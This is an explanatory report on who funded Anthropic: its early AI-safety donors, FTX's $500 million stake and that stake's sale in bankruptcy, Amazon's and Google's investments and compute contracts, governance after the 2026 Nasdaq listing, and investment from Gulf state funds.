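# Who funded Anthropic: early safety donors, FTX, Amazon, Google and Gulf states

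## The first investors: Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX, 2021 to 2024

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Seven people founded it in early 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its chief executive and president. Anthropic first offered shares to the public in November 2026, pricing 980 million of them at $83.00 each for a Nasdaq listing (Anthropic, 2026).

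Until then the company raised its money privately, and the kind of investor changed as its costs grew. The first were wealthy donors worried about the risks of AI, followed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then Amazon and Google, and from 2025 investment funds owned by Gulf states. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, put the total raised at $118.15 billion after the May 2026 funding round. The founders had set out to make AI safe and needed very large sums to do it, so outsiders have argued at each stage about what the investors received in return.

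### Why the founders left OpenAI

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the 2020 language model that took more than half of the company's computing power. He did not control when OpenAI released its models, how it deployed them or whom it employed. *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a Big Technology profile based on more than two dozen interviews, reports that a group of colleagues formed around him and fell out with the leadership over these matters. Jack Clark, who became a co-founder of Anthropic, recalled that the group spent half its time trying to convince others of its views. Explaining the break, Amodei said that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and sincere, or the people working for them are "just contributing to something bad". Some people at OpenAI saw his concern with safety as a way to take control of the company. The group left in December 2020.

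In an earlier interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei gave a drier explanation. He said the people who left believed that AI models would keep improving as developers trained them with more computing power. They also thought computing power alone would not give a model good values, so developers would have to work on alignment too, the problem of making a system pursue what people want. The first belief meant the new company would have to spend enormous sums, and the second made it attractive to a few rich people who already gave money to reduce the dangers of AI.

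Those people belonged to the AI safety community, which is made up of researchers, funders, charities and writers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many of the community's early donors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. Big Technology describes the movement as close to Anthropic in the company's first years, when several effective altruists bought shares in it.

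### Rounds, valuations and votes

A private company raises money in funding rounds, in which it creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. The rounds are usually named by letter, starting with Series A. The post-money valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. An investor who pays $10 million at a post-money valuation of $100 million owns a tenth of the company. If the company later sells new shares to somebody else, the first investor keeps the same number of shares, but they make up a smaller part of the company. This is called dilution, and it can happen even when the investor's shares have become worth far more.

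Ordinary shares give their owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote on matters such as who sits on its board. A company can also sell shares that carry the claim but no vote. Anthropic calls its current non-voting shares Class N. They have the same rights as its ordinary Class A shares, except on voting and conversion, under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October draft of the prospectus for the listing.

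Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a purpose written into its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Investors can still take profits. Directors may accept a lower profit for the sake of the purpose, but the legal form does not specify when they should.

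### The Series A, May 2021

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. It meant to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. The company had no product to sell, and Dario Amodei said it expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led the round. He had funded research on the dangers of AI for years, and he later voiced doubts about backing companies like Anthropic. The other investors Anthropic named were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit funder.

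Not all of this money was invested out of concern for AI safety. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, knew Amodei socially and told Big Technology that he had invested in the person more than the concept, because an investor at that stage has "essentially no data" on revenue, market or product. He expected Anthropic to be a very interesting research lab. Amodei had promised him that the company would stay very small, but Schmidt said he did not keep that promise.

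Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic in his own name. Accounts of Anthropic's origins sometimes credit the investment to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but it does not appear among the investors Anthropic named. The two are easily confused because Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away, and it was one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Unlike a research grant, Moskovitz's investment gave him a stake that would make him richer if Anthropic did well. He later moved shares to a nonprofit.

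### FTX's $500 million

In April 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised $580 million in a Series B, more than four times as much as in its first round, to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of big models. The company then had around 40 employees. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round. He was the founder and chief executive of FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies, and he also owned Alameda Research, a trading firm. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. The new investors included Caroline Ellison of Alameda and Nishad Singh, who ran engineering at FTX, both of whom later pleaded guilty to fraud.

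Drawing on New York Times reporting, Grigera Naón writes in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026) that Bankman-Fried and Amodei met through mutual acquaintances shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and that both worried about powerful AI. Bankman-Fried was also an effective altruist. His companies invested $500 million, and the other investors in the round contributed about $80 million.

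Some published accounts date FTX's investment to 2021, others to 2022, and a few to November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. The first two dates are both defensible. According to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an entity linked to Alameda committed the $500 million in October 2021, and the money converted into about 44.5 million preferred shares in the Series B the following year. Basis Desk produces its articles by machine from other outlets' reporting, so it is weak evidence on its own, but its chronology fits better sources. The FTX estate's court motion of February 2024, as reported by cryptonewz (2024), dates the investment to 2021, and Anthropic's announcement lists Bankman-Fried as the leader of a round that closed in 2022. FTX therefore committed the money in October 2021 and received its shares by April 2022.

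FTX paid $500 million for 44.5 million shares, or about $11.23 a share. Big Technology gives the stake as 13.56% of the company, which implies roughly 330 million shares in all and a post-money valuation of about $3.7 billion. By January 2024, according to the estate's motion, the same shares came to 7.84%. FTX had sold none of them, but Anthropic had kept issuing shares to other investors, bringing the total to roughly 570 million.

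Bankman-Fried got no board seat, and his shares carried no votes. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that he chose these terms because he had seen enough "red flags", although Bankman-Fried had looked like a good fit, an optimist about AI's progress who cared about safety. Bankman-Fried's conduct, he added, proved to be far more "extreme and bad" than he had imagined. Amodei said this long after the fraud came to light, when he had every reason to recall having been wary, and he did not make clear what the red flags were. The terms are stronger evidence that he was wary, because a founder who withholds all votes from the investor supplying most of a round is either worried about that investor or in a very strong position. The terms also meant, though nobody could have planned for it, that when FTX went bankrupt, its administrators took over a valuable asset but gained no say in how Anthropic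 was run.

If the warning signs Amodei described justified keeping Bankman-Fried off the board, they might also have justified asking where the half a billion dollars had come from.

### Where the money came from

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. Customer accounts were $8 billion short. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. The court also ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. He still maintains that he is innocent, as he told Fox Business from prison (Li, 2026, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*).

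Prosecutors argued that Bankman-Fried had let Alameda spend FTX customers' deposits on investments, political donations and its own trading losses. Basis Desk states that the $500 million for Anthropic consisted of customer deposits. Grigera Naón writes only that, at the time of the Anthropic investment, Bankman-Fried was also illegally using customers' money to make numerous other bets. Her version is closer to what a guilty verdict can establish, since the jury had to decide whether he ran a fraudulent scheme and did not have to trace each purchase. The two versions differ little in practice, because Alameda was drawing on customer money while it made investments on this scale, and once a firm has pooled stolen money with its own, every large purchase leaves less to repay customers. Most of the $500 million should probably count as customers' money in that sense, whichever account it came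 from.

The convictions concern what Bankman-Fried and his colleagues knew and did, and none of this is a finding against Anthropic. In April 2022, FTX still appeared to be one of the soundest businesses in its industry.

### The sale in bankruptcy

Control of the shares passed to the FTX estate, which gathers the bankrupt company's assets to repay its creditors. John J. Ray III took over as chief executive of FTX in November 2022. The estate looked for a buyer for the Anthropic stake in 2023 but halted the sale that June.

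The delay helped the estate. Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and by December the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $18 billion. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* calculated that this made the FTX stake worth around $1.4 billion. In early February 2024 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell all or part of the holding "at different times, and by different means", and to time its sales around Anthropic's fundraising. The judge agreed later that month. By then the value of the shares was in some doubt. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* cited a New York Times report that valued the company at $15 billion instead of $18 billion.

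In March the estate agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of the total, to 24 buyers for $884 million. Court documents cited in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* show that more than half of the money came from one investor in Abu Dhabi. The estate reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers. The trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had worked for three years after university, paid $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity paid $50 million. The estate sold the remaining 15 million shares later in 2024 for over $450 million. Grigera Naón attributes the whole $1.34 billion that the estate eventually received to Jane Street, but the court documents contradict this.

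| Date | Event | Shares | Price per share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to April 2022 | FTX and Alameda buy | 44.5 million | about $11.23 | $500 million |
| March 2024 | Estate agrees first sale | 29.5 million | about $30 | $884 million |
| Later in 2024 | Estate sells the rest | 15 million | about $30 | over $450 million |

The estate received about 2.7 times what FTX had paid, a gain of about $840 million. If 7.84% of Anthropic sold for $1.34 billion, the buyers valued the whole company at about $17 billion, between the two valuations the press was reporting that winter. Grigera Naón's description of "firesale prices" therefore does not fit the market of 2024, although it is understandable in hindsight.

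What FTX's old shares would be worth today depends on a stock split, in which a company divides each existing share into several smaller ones. Published figures imply a ratio of ten to one. Basis Desk values the old holding at $43.28 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, or 445.4 million shares, ten times the original 44.54 million. An independent check gives nearly the same ratio. Forge Global reports that investors paid $589.01 a share in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, which implies 1.64 billion shares. *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026) counts about 18.14 billion shares at the listing on the broadest measure, including some 1.27 billion newly sold. The remaining 16.87 billion is about ten times the May figure.

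Adjusted for a ten-for-one split, FTX's old holding would be worth about $37 billion at the listing price of $83.00, nearly 28 times what the estate got for it. Further dilution would have cut the stake from 7.84% to about 3.4% of shares outstanding.

Bankman-Fried has criticized the administrators for selling, but they had little choice. They owed cash to people who had been waiting since 2022, and in early 2024 nobody could promise them that a company worth $17 billion would be worth more than $1 trillion within three years. Even a holder who had kept the shares until the listing could not have freely sold them that week. According to Bercea, substantially all existing shareholders accepted limits on selling for up to 180 days, and certain holders of more than 0.5% accepted limits for up to a year.

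### Stolen money and repaid customers

Critics still tie Anthropic to Bankman-Fried. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), a column on the conservative site HotAir, also ties the company to effective altruism. The financial claim is stronger than Anthropic's present size would suggest. FTX supplied $500 million of the $704 million raised in the Series A and Series B, or 71%. That is less than half of one percent of the $118 billion Anthropic had raised by May 2026, but the FTX money paid for computing when the company had no product to sell. Other investors might have stepped in had Bankman-Fried stayed away, since Anthropic had already raised money without him in Tallinn's round, although on a much smaller scale.

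FTX's customers got their money back, and the Anthropic shares helped. Their sale raised $1.34 billion, about a sixth of the $8 billion shortfall, and few of Bankman-Fried's purchases turned out so well. The repayment is the usual defense of him, but two things weaken it. The money came from the investors who bought the shares in 2024, while Anthropic kept the original $500 million, as companies normally do when their shares are resold. The profit was also luck for the customers, who had not agreed to bet on an AI company and would have borne the loss had it failed. Lewis Kaplan, the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, dismissed this line of argument when the defense tried it. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence because he can pay his victims back.

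Repayment also did not put the customers where they would have been without the fraud. The estate's plan valued their claims at the cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, near the bottom of the market, and some customers asked the court to reject the plan for that reason. A customer with one bitcoin at FTX had a claim of less than $17,000, but a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 by the time the estate sold its first Anthropic shares.

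## Amazon and Google: investors, suppliers and rivals, 2023 to 2026

By the time the FTX estate sold its last Anthropic shares in 2024, Amazon and Google had become Anthropic's main source of money. They are two of its largest shareholders, and Anthropic rents computing power from both, through Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. Both companies also design their own AI chips and compete with Anthropic by selling their own AI models, Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini, to many of the businesses that might buy Claude.

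### What each company pledged and paid

Google invested before Amazon. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had paid about $300 million for a stake of around 10%. Google promised up to $2 billion more later that year and a further $1 billion in early 2025, for a total of up to about $3.3 billion. An anonymous compilation, *anthropic follow the money*, gives a total of over $3 billion from filings in Google's antitrust trial. It also reports that the terms give Google no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. The compilation is weak evidence on its own, but its total fits the announced deals.

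Amazon followed in September 2023, promising up to $4 billion, and committed another $4 billion in November 2024. The $8 billion arrived in instalments, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Much of it was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. A noteholder gains if the company's value rises, and ranks ahead of shareholders for repayment if the company fails.

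The pledges of April 2026 were far larger. Amazon paid $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and the other $30 billion dependent on targets. Headline totals included both these figures and the earlier investments, but much of the money had still not reached Anthropic when it listed in November.

Amazon had paid about $18 billion by then, according to its quarterly report, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That total includes the original $8 billion, the $5 billion from April and $5 billion of the later money. The remaining $15 billion expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to the July filing quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Google had paid about $23 billion before the listing and bought roughly $10 billion of shares alongside it. Zinner's *Anthropic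 After the IPO* (2026) notes that this purchase counted toward the April pledge, so adding it to the $40 billion would count the same money twice.

| Investor | Pledged since 2023 | Paid before the listing | Paid alongside the listing | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $33 billion | about $18 billion | none | up to $15 billion |
| Google | about $43 billion | about $23 billion | about $10 billion | up to $10 billion |

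### The listing and the value of the stakes

Anthropic's ordinary shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering raised $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the $83 listing price. By Zinner's count, five of these seven companies already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

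Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google held 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion. The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion between them, for a paper gain of about $260 billion. The percentages are based on existing shares, which these figures imply numbered about 13.3 billion. The $1.5 trillion valuation in press reports also counts shares Anthropic may have to issue later, so applying 14.6% to it would overstate Amazon's present holding by almost $60 billion.

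Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic accounted for most of the $62.9 billion that Amazon gained on its private investments between January and September 2026. The same rise in Anthropic's value produced a loss in Anthropic's own accounts, because a company that owes convertible notes may have to record them at their current value, which rises with the share price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October draft of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes a loss of about $80 billion to this revaluation and puts Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion. Valuing the notes also involves a lot of judgment. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found a $15.7 billion difference between Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes.

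### How the money circulates

When Amazon buys Anthropic's shares or notes, Anthropic can spend the cash on renting servers from AWS, and Amazon records the rent as revenue. If the extra computing power helps Anthropic grow, Amazon's stake also gains value. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) describes the industry's structure as circular and asks how a downturn would affect people who own no AI shares. Critics of such arrangements worry that suppliers are funding the sales they report, and that those sales will vanish once they stop investing.

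Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. These are compute commitments, contracts to pay for a minimum amount of computing capacity "regardless of actual usage", as the prospectus puts it. There is one condition in Anthropic's favor. The cash is due only as the suppliers hand over the capacity, as Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains. (Microsoft is the third, with $44.9 billion.)

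The two commitments come to $231.3 billion, about four and a half times what Amazon and Google have paid in. Even if Anthropic returned every dollar of their investment as rent, more than three-quarters of the money would have to come from elsewhere. The term "circular financing" fits 2025 better. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year. Investors' money must therefore have covered at least half the bill. A year later those costs had fallen to 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion out of $16.3 billion, so customers' payments could cover them.

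Anthropic may not be able to keep paying its suppliers for long unless it keeps growing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and compute commitments to all suppliers of $895.4 billion. Zinner puts the contractual payments due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, which is less than those payments, and Anthropic also has salaries to pay. It kept about $117 billion from the listing after fees, so it could survive a bad year, but to meet its commitments it would have to become much bigger than it was when it signed the contracts.

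Customers' money also passes through the cloud companies. A business with an AWS account can buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, and Amazon keeps a fee. Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to prospectus figures that Lichtenberg cites. EconoTimes reports a share of 48% for the first half of 2026, and the two figures together imply roughly 40% in the third quarter. A customer's dollar can go to Amazon, reach Anthropic minus the fee, and return to Amazon as rent for servers. This loop is less worrying than the one critics describe, because the dollar came from a customer who wanted to use Claude.

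### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

All of Amazon's and Google's shares are Class N, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Under the terms in the October draft, Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon cannot gain votes by holding its shares longer.

Such a buyer would still hold a minority of the votes. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, so the founders can win a general vote even if every other shareholder opposes them.

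Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Anthropic created the trust to help balance profit against its public purpose. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Serving trustees appoint new ones. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

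The trust's power to restrain the founders is less certain. Mowshowitz reads the draft as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. He expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who could say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Amazon and Google could not do so through a shareholder vote, and on Mowshowitz's reading, the trust might not be able to either if the founders and staff were united.

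Amazon could increase its share of the profits by converting its remaining notes into shares. If it converted all of them, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company, and the extra shares would be worth about $128 billion at the listing price. The terms let it convert only while its stake is at or below 12%. It already holds 14.6% of the existing shares, so if the contract counts shares in the same way, Amazon cannot convert more for now. Amazon could have waived the limit for the listing but chose not to, so the cap looks more like something Amazon wanted than a defense Anthropic imposed. Google's stake was also capped by contract, at 15%, when court documents revealed it.

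### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google have no votes or board seats at Anthropic, as their defenders often stress, so neither can remove a director or force a merger through a shareholder vote. They may still be able to influence the company by other means. OpenAI's investors also had no right to elect or remove its board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Stokel-Walker attributes his return to a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors.

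Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and it calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". A prospectus lists every risk that shareholders might later sue over, so the wording does not show that anything has gone wrong, but several of the risks Anthropic describes are specific.

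The supply of chips is probably the cloud companies' strongest lever over Anthropic. Anthropic warns that they may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, including competitors in which they have invested. A delay could seriously harm Anthropic when chips are scarce. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling for capacity after unexpected demand for its coding and office products. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, and still called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

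Anthropic has tried to spread its risk across several suppliers. Amazon and Google account for only about a quarter of its total compute commitments, and it also rents from Microsoft and SpaceX. But some of the apparent alternatives are tied to Google. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion, and Broadcom helps make Google's TPU chips. Moving work between kinds of chip also takes time, because engineers have to adapt the software.

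Tying money to targets gives the investors some influence over Anthropic's priorities. The contracts published with the October filing let Google tie $30 billion to revenue targets, and they link Amazon's money to computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the targets. A revenue target rewards fast growth, and a company that held back a model for safety reasons might miss it. Google had real leverage in April, when $30 billion was at stake. It had less by late November, when it had only $10 billion left to withhold and Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion from its listing.

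Sales are harder to replace. Anthropic gets 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, so it would suffer if Amazon or Google raised their fees or steered customers toward Nova or Gemini. Fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, though growing sales would explain much of that. The arrangements also give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". That information would be very useful to a Google salesperson competing for a contract, but whether sales staff see it depends on Google's internal rules.

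All of these are opportunities for pressure, but Zinner rightly cautions that a supplier's contractual rights do not show that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic. If they damaged it, they would lose heavily on their shares in it and put at risk a customer that has promised them $231 billion.

The best-documented case of an investor acting against Anthropic's immediate interests is Amazon's reported warning to US officials in June 2026, which involved none of these levers. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised security concerns about the models with senior officials that week, according to one unnamed person in the Reuters report published as The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns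 about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, relays a fuller Wall Street Journal account, in which Jassy told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information for cyberattacks.

The case is weak evidence that Amazon uses its position to control Anthropic. Other technology leaders also raised concerns, and Reuters did not report that Jassy had asked for a ban. Amazon stood to lose sales and share value from a ban, so concern about security is a more plausible motive than weakening a rival. The case does show that a large partner can affect Anthropic's business without a vote, because officials take calls from the partner's chief executive.

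### What the competition authorities decided

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, opened an inquiry under its chair, Lina Khan, ordering Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. The staff report of January 2025 described contracts that gave cloud companies shares in AI developers, rights to some of their revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted. Developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. FTC staff warned that the deals could make it harder to switch suppliers, limit other firms' access to computing power and expose sensitive technical and business information. The inquiry was a study, and the FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

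Britain's Competition and Markets Authority declined to open full investigations of either investment. In September 2024 it found that it lacked jurisdiction over Amazon's deal, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of the market was too small. It therefore did not settle how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic. In November the authority concluded that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. The Google decision is better evidence of Anthropic's independence than the Amazon decision, since a company can have material influence without holding a majority of votes.

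The US Justice Department came closest to breaking one of the two companies' ties to Anthropic. After a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search, the department asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying a ban could have unintended consequences, and asked instead for Google to give advance notice of future AI investments.

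During the British inquiries, Amazon said it had no board seat or decision-making power at Anthropic, and Google said it demanded no exclusive rights to Anthropic's technology. Anthropic said it was independent and free to work with other companies, and its later contracts with Microsoft and SpaceX support the second claim. The companies' replies are less convincing on prices and chip supply, since Anthropic now lists conflicts in both areas among its risks.

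Khan, who had by then left the FTC, told Axios in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. When the authorities reached their conclusions, Google had invested just over $3 billion and Amazon at most $8 billion. The contracts that commit Anthropic to pay the two companies at least $231 billion run from spring 2026, more than a year after the last of those decisions.

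## Gulf state money, 2024 to 2026

The Gulf funds that began buying Anthropic shares in 2024 supplied only cash, whereas Amazon and Google also supplied chips and customers. Critics object mainly to the governments behind the funds. Unelected monarchs rule Abu Dhabi and Qatar, while Anthropic has long argued that democracies must lead in AI.

### Abu Dhabi and the FTX shares

The first large Gulf purchase came through the FTX bankruptcy. In March 2024 an affiliate of Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state-owned investment funds, agreed to buy $500 million of the FTX estate's Anthropic shares. At about $30 each, that was some 16.7 million shares, or almost 3% of the company. The payment went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

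Saudi investors could not take part in the sale. Anthropic made that decision, although the estate was the seller, according to unnamed sources in a CNBC report relayed by The Block. One of them said that Anthropic executives had cited national security. The founders were not running the sale but had a right to reject buyers, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. They evidently did not use that right against Mubadala's affiliate.

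The reports do not explain why Saudi but not Emirati money threatened national security. Both countries are Gulf monarchies and US security partners, and the shares on sale were a small minority stake whichever country bought them.

### Amodei's message to staff

Dario Amodei wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", partly so that authoritarian states could not overpower them.

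On 20 July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message, which WIRED obtained and published, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. He estimated that the region had "easily $100B or more" in available capital and argued that Anthropic needed access to it to stay at the frontier of AI development. His argument relies on the belief behind Anthropic's founding, that a developer worried about AI can do more good at the frontier than behind it. If that is right, turning down the money could also harm safety, because less careful companies could take it and pull ahead. At least one competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, already had Gulf investors. Qatar's and Oman's state funds and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding had invested in it in December 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

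Amodei conceded that the plan would enrich "dictators". In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that he was "not thrilled" about that. He also saw that the prospect of later rounds would give the investors leverage. A company that hopes for more investment has a reason to keep its investors happy, even if they have asked for nothing. He expected outsiders to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy.

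Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was willing to sell shares to Gulf states but opposed building AI data centers in the region. OpenAI, by contrast, had announced a data center project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 with G42, an Emirati AI company.

Anthropic turned away Saudi Arabia in 2024 but let Abu Dhabi invest. In 2025, Anthropic instead planned to ask for Gulf money itself and keep it. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an "ethical reversal" after past opposition to money from authoritarian regimes, which overstates how strict the earlier policy was.

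### Does the line between money and data centers hold?

A government can cut off the electricity to a data center in its country, send police into the building or compel the operator to cooperate. If a developer stores its models there, someone may copy them. A minority shareholder can do none of this, and Anthropic can spend the shareholder's money on servers in the United States.

Abu Dhabi's needs also differ from Anthropic's. It already has a great deal of money, but it needs American permission to import the most advanced AI chips. A data center would therefore give it access to something scarcer than profits from Anthropic shares. Anthropic reasons similarly about China. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor the United States could control in its competition with Beijing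 (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

The distinction does less to answer the worry about leverage, because the same people can be involved in both investments and data centers. G42, OpenAI's partner in the Abu Dhabi project, is also a founder of MGX, the Emirati fund that became Anthropic's most prominent Gulf investor. A fund with interests in both could offer a larger investment in return for a local data center, or just hint that it would welcome one. The distinction would then hold only if Anthropic were willing to give up money it had said it needed.

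Anthropic's decision to keep Saudi investors out of the FTX sale also raises a problem for Amodei's distinction. Anthropic cited national security, which it had little reason to do if a minority shareholding is purely financial. If such a shareholding can be a security risk, Anthropic needs to explain why the UAE and Qatar are safe. It could reasonably answer that some governments are riskier than others, but that is a judgment about particular states, which it would have to add to its general rule about money and data centers.

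### Qatar and MGX invest

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, came first. In September 2025, less than two months after the message, Anthropic named it as a significant investor in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion. The American firm ICONIQ led the round, and other investors included BlackRock funds, a Canadian teachers' pension plan and GIC, which invests for the government of Singapore.

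The Abu Dhabi fund MGX joined Anthropic's investors in February 2026 as one of several co-leads of a $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's leaders conceived the fund in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI, and that it was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets by the time it co-led the round. Mubadala and G42 launched it in 2024. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president, which makes it harder to treat MGX as an ordinary financial investor. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) ranks the UAE as the Gulf state with the most money invested in private AI developers.

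MGX announced that it had invested in Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026, and QIA also invested, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. In a social media post quoted by The National (2026), MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" and more computing power for Claude. MGX bought again at the listing in November.

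| Date | Transaction | Gulf buyer | What the buyer paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | FTX estate's share sale | Mubadala affiliate | $500 million |
| September 2025 | $13 billion round | QIA | undisclosed |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round | MGX | undisclosed |
| May 2026 | $65 billion round | MGX and QIA | undisclosed |
| November 2026 | Nasdaq listing | MGX | undisclosed |

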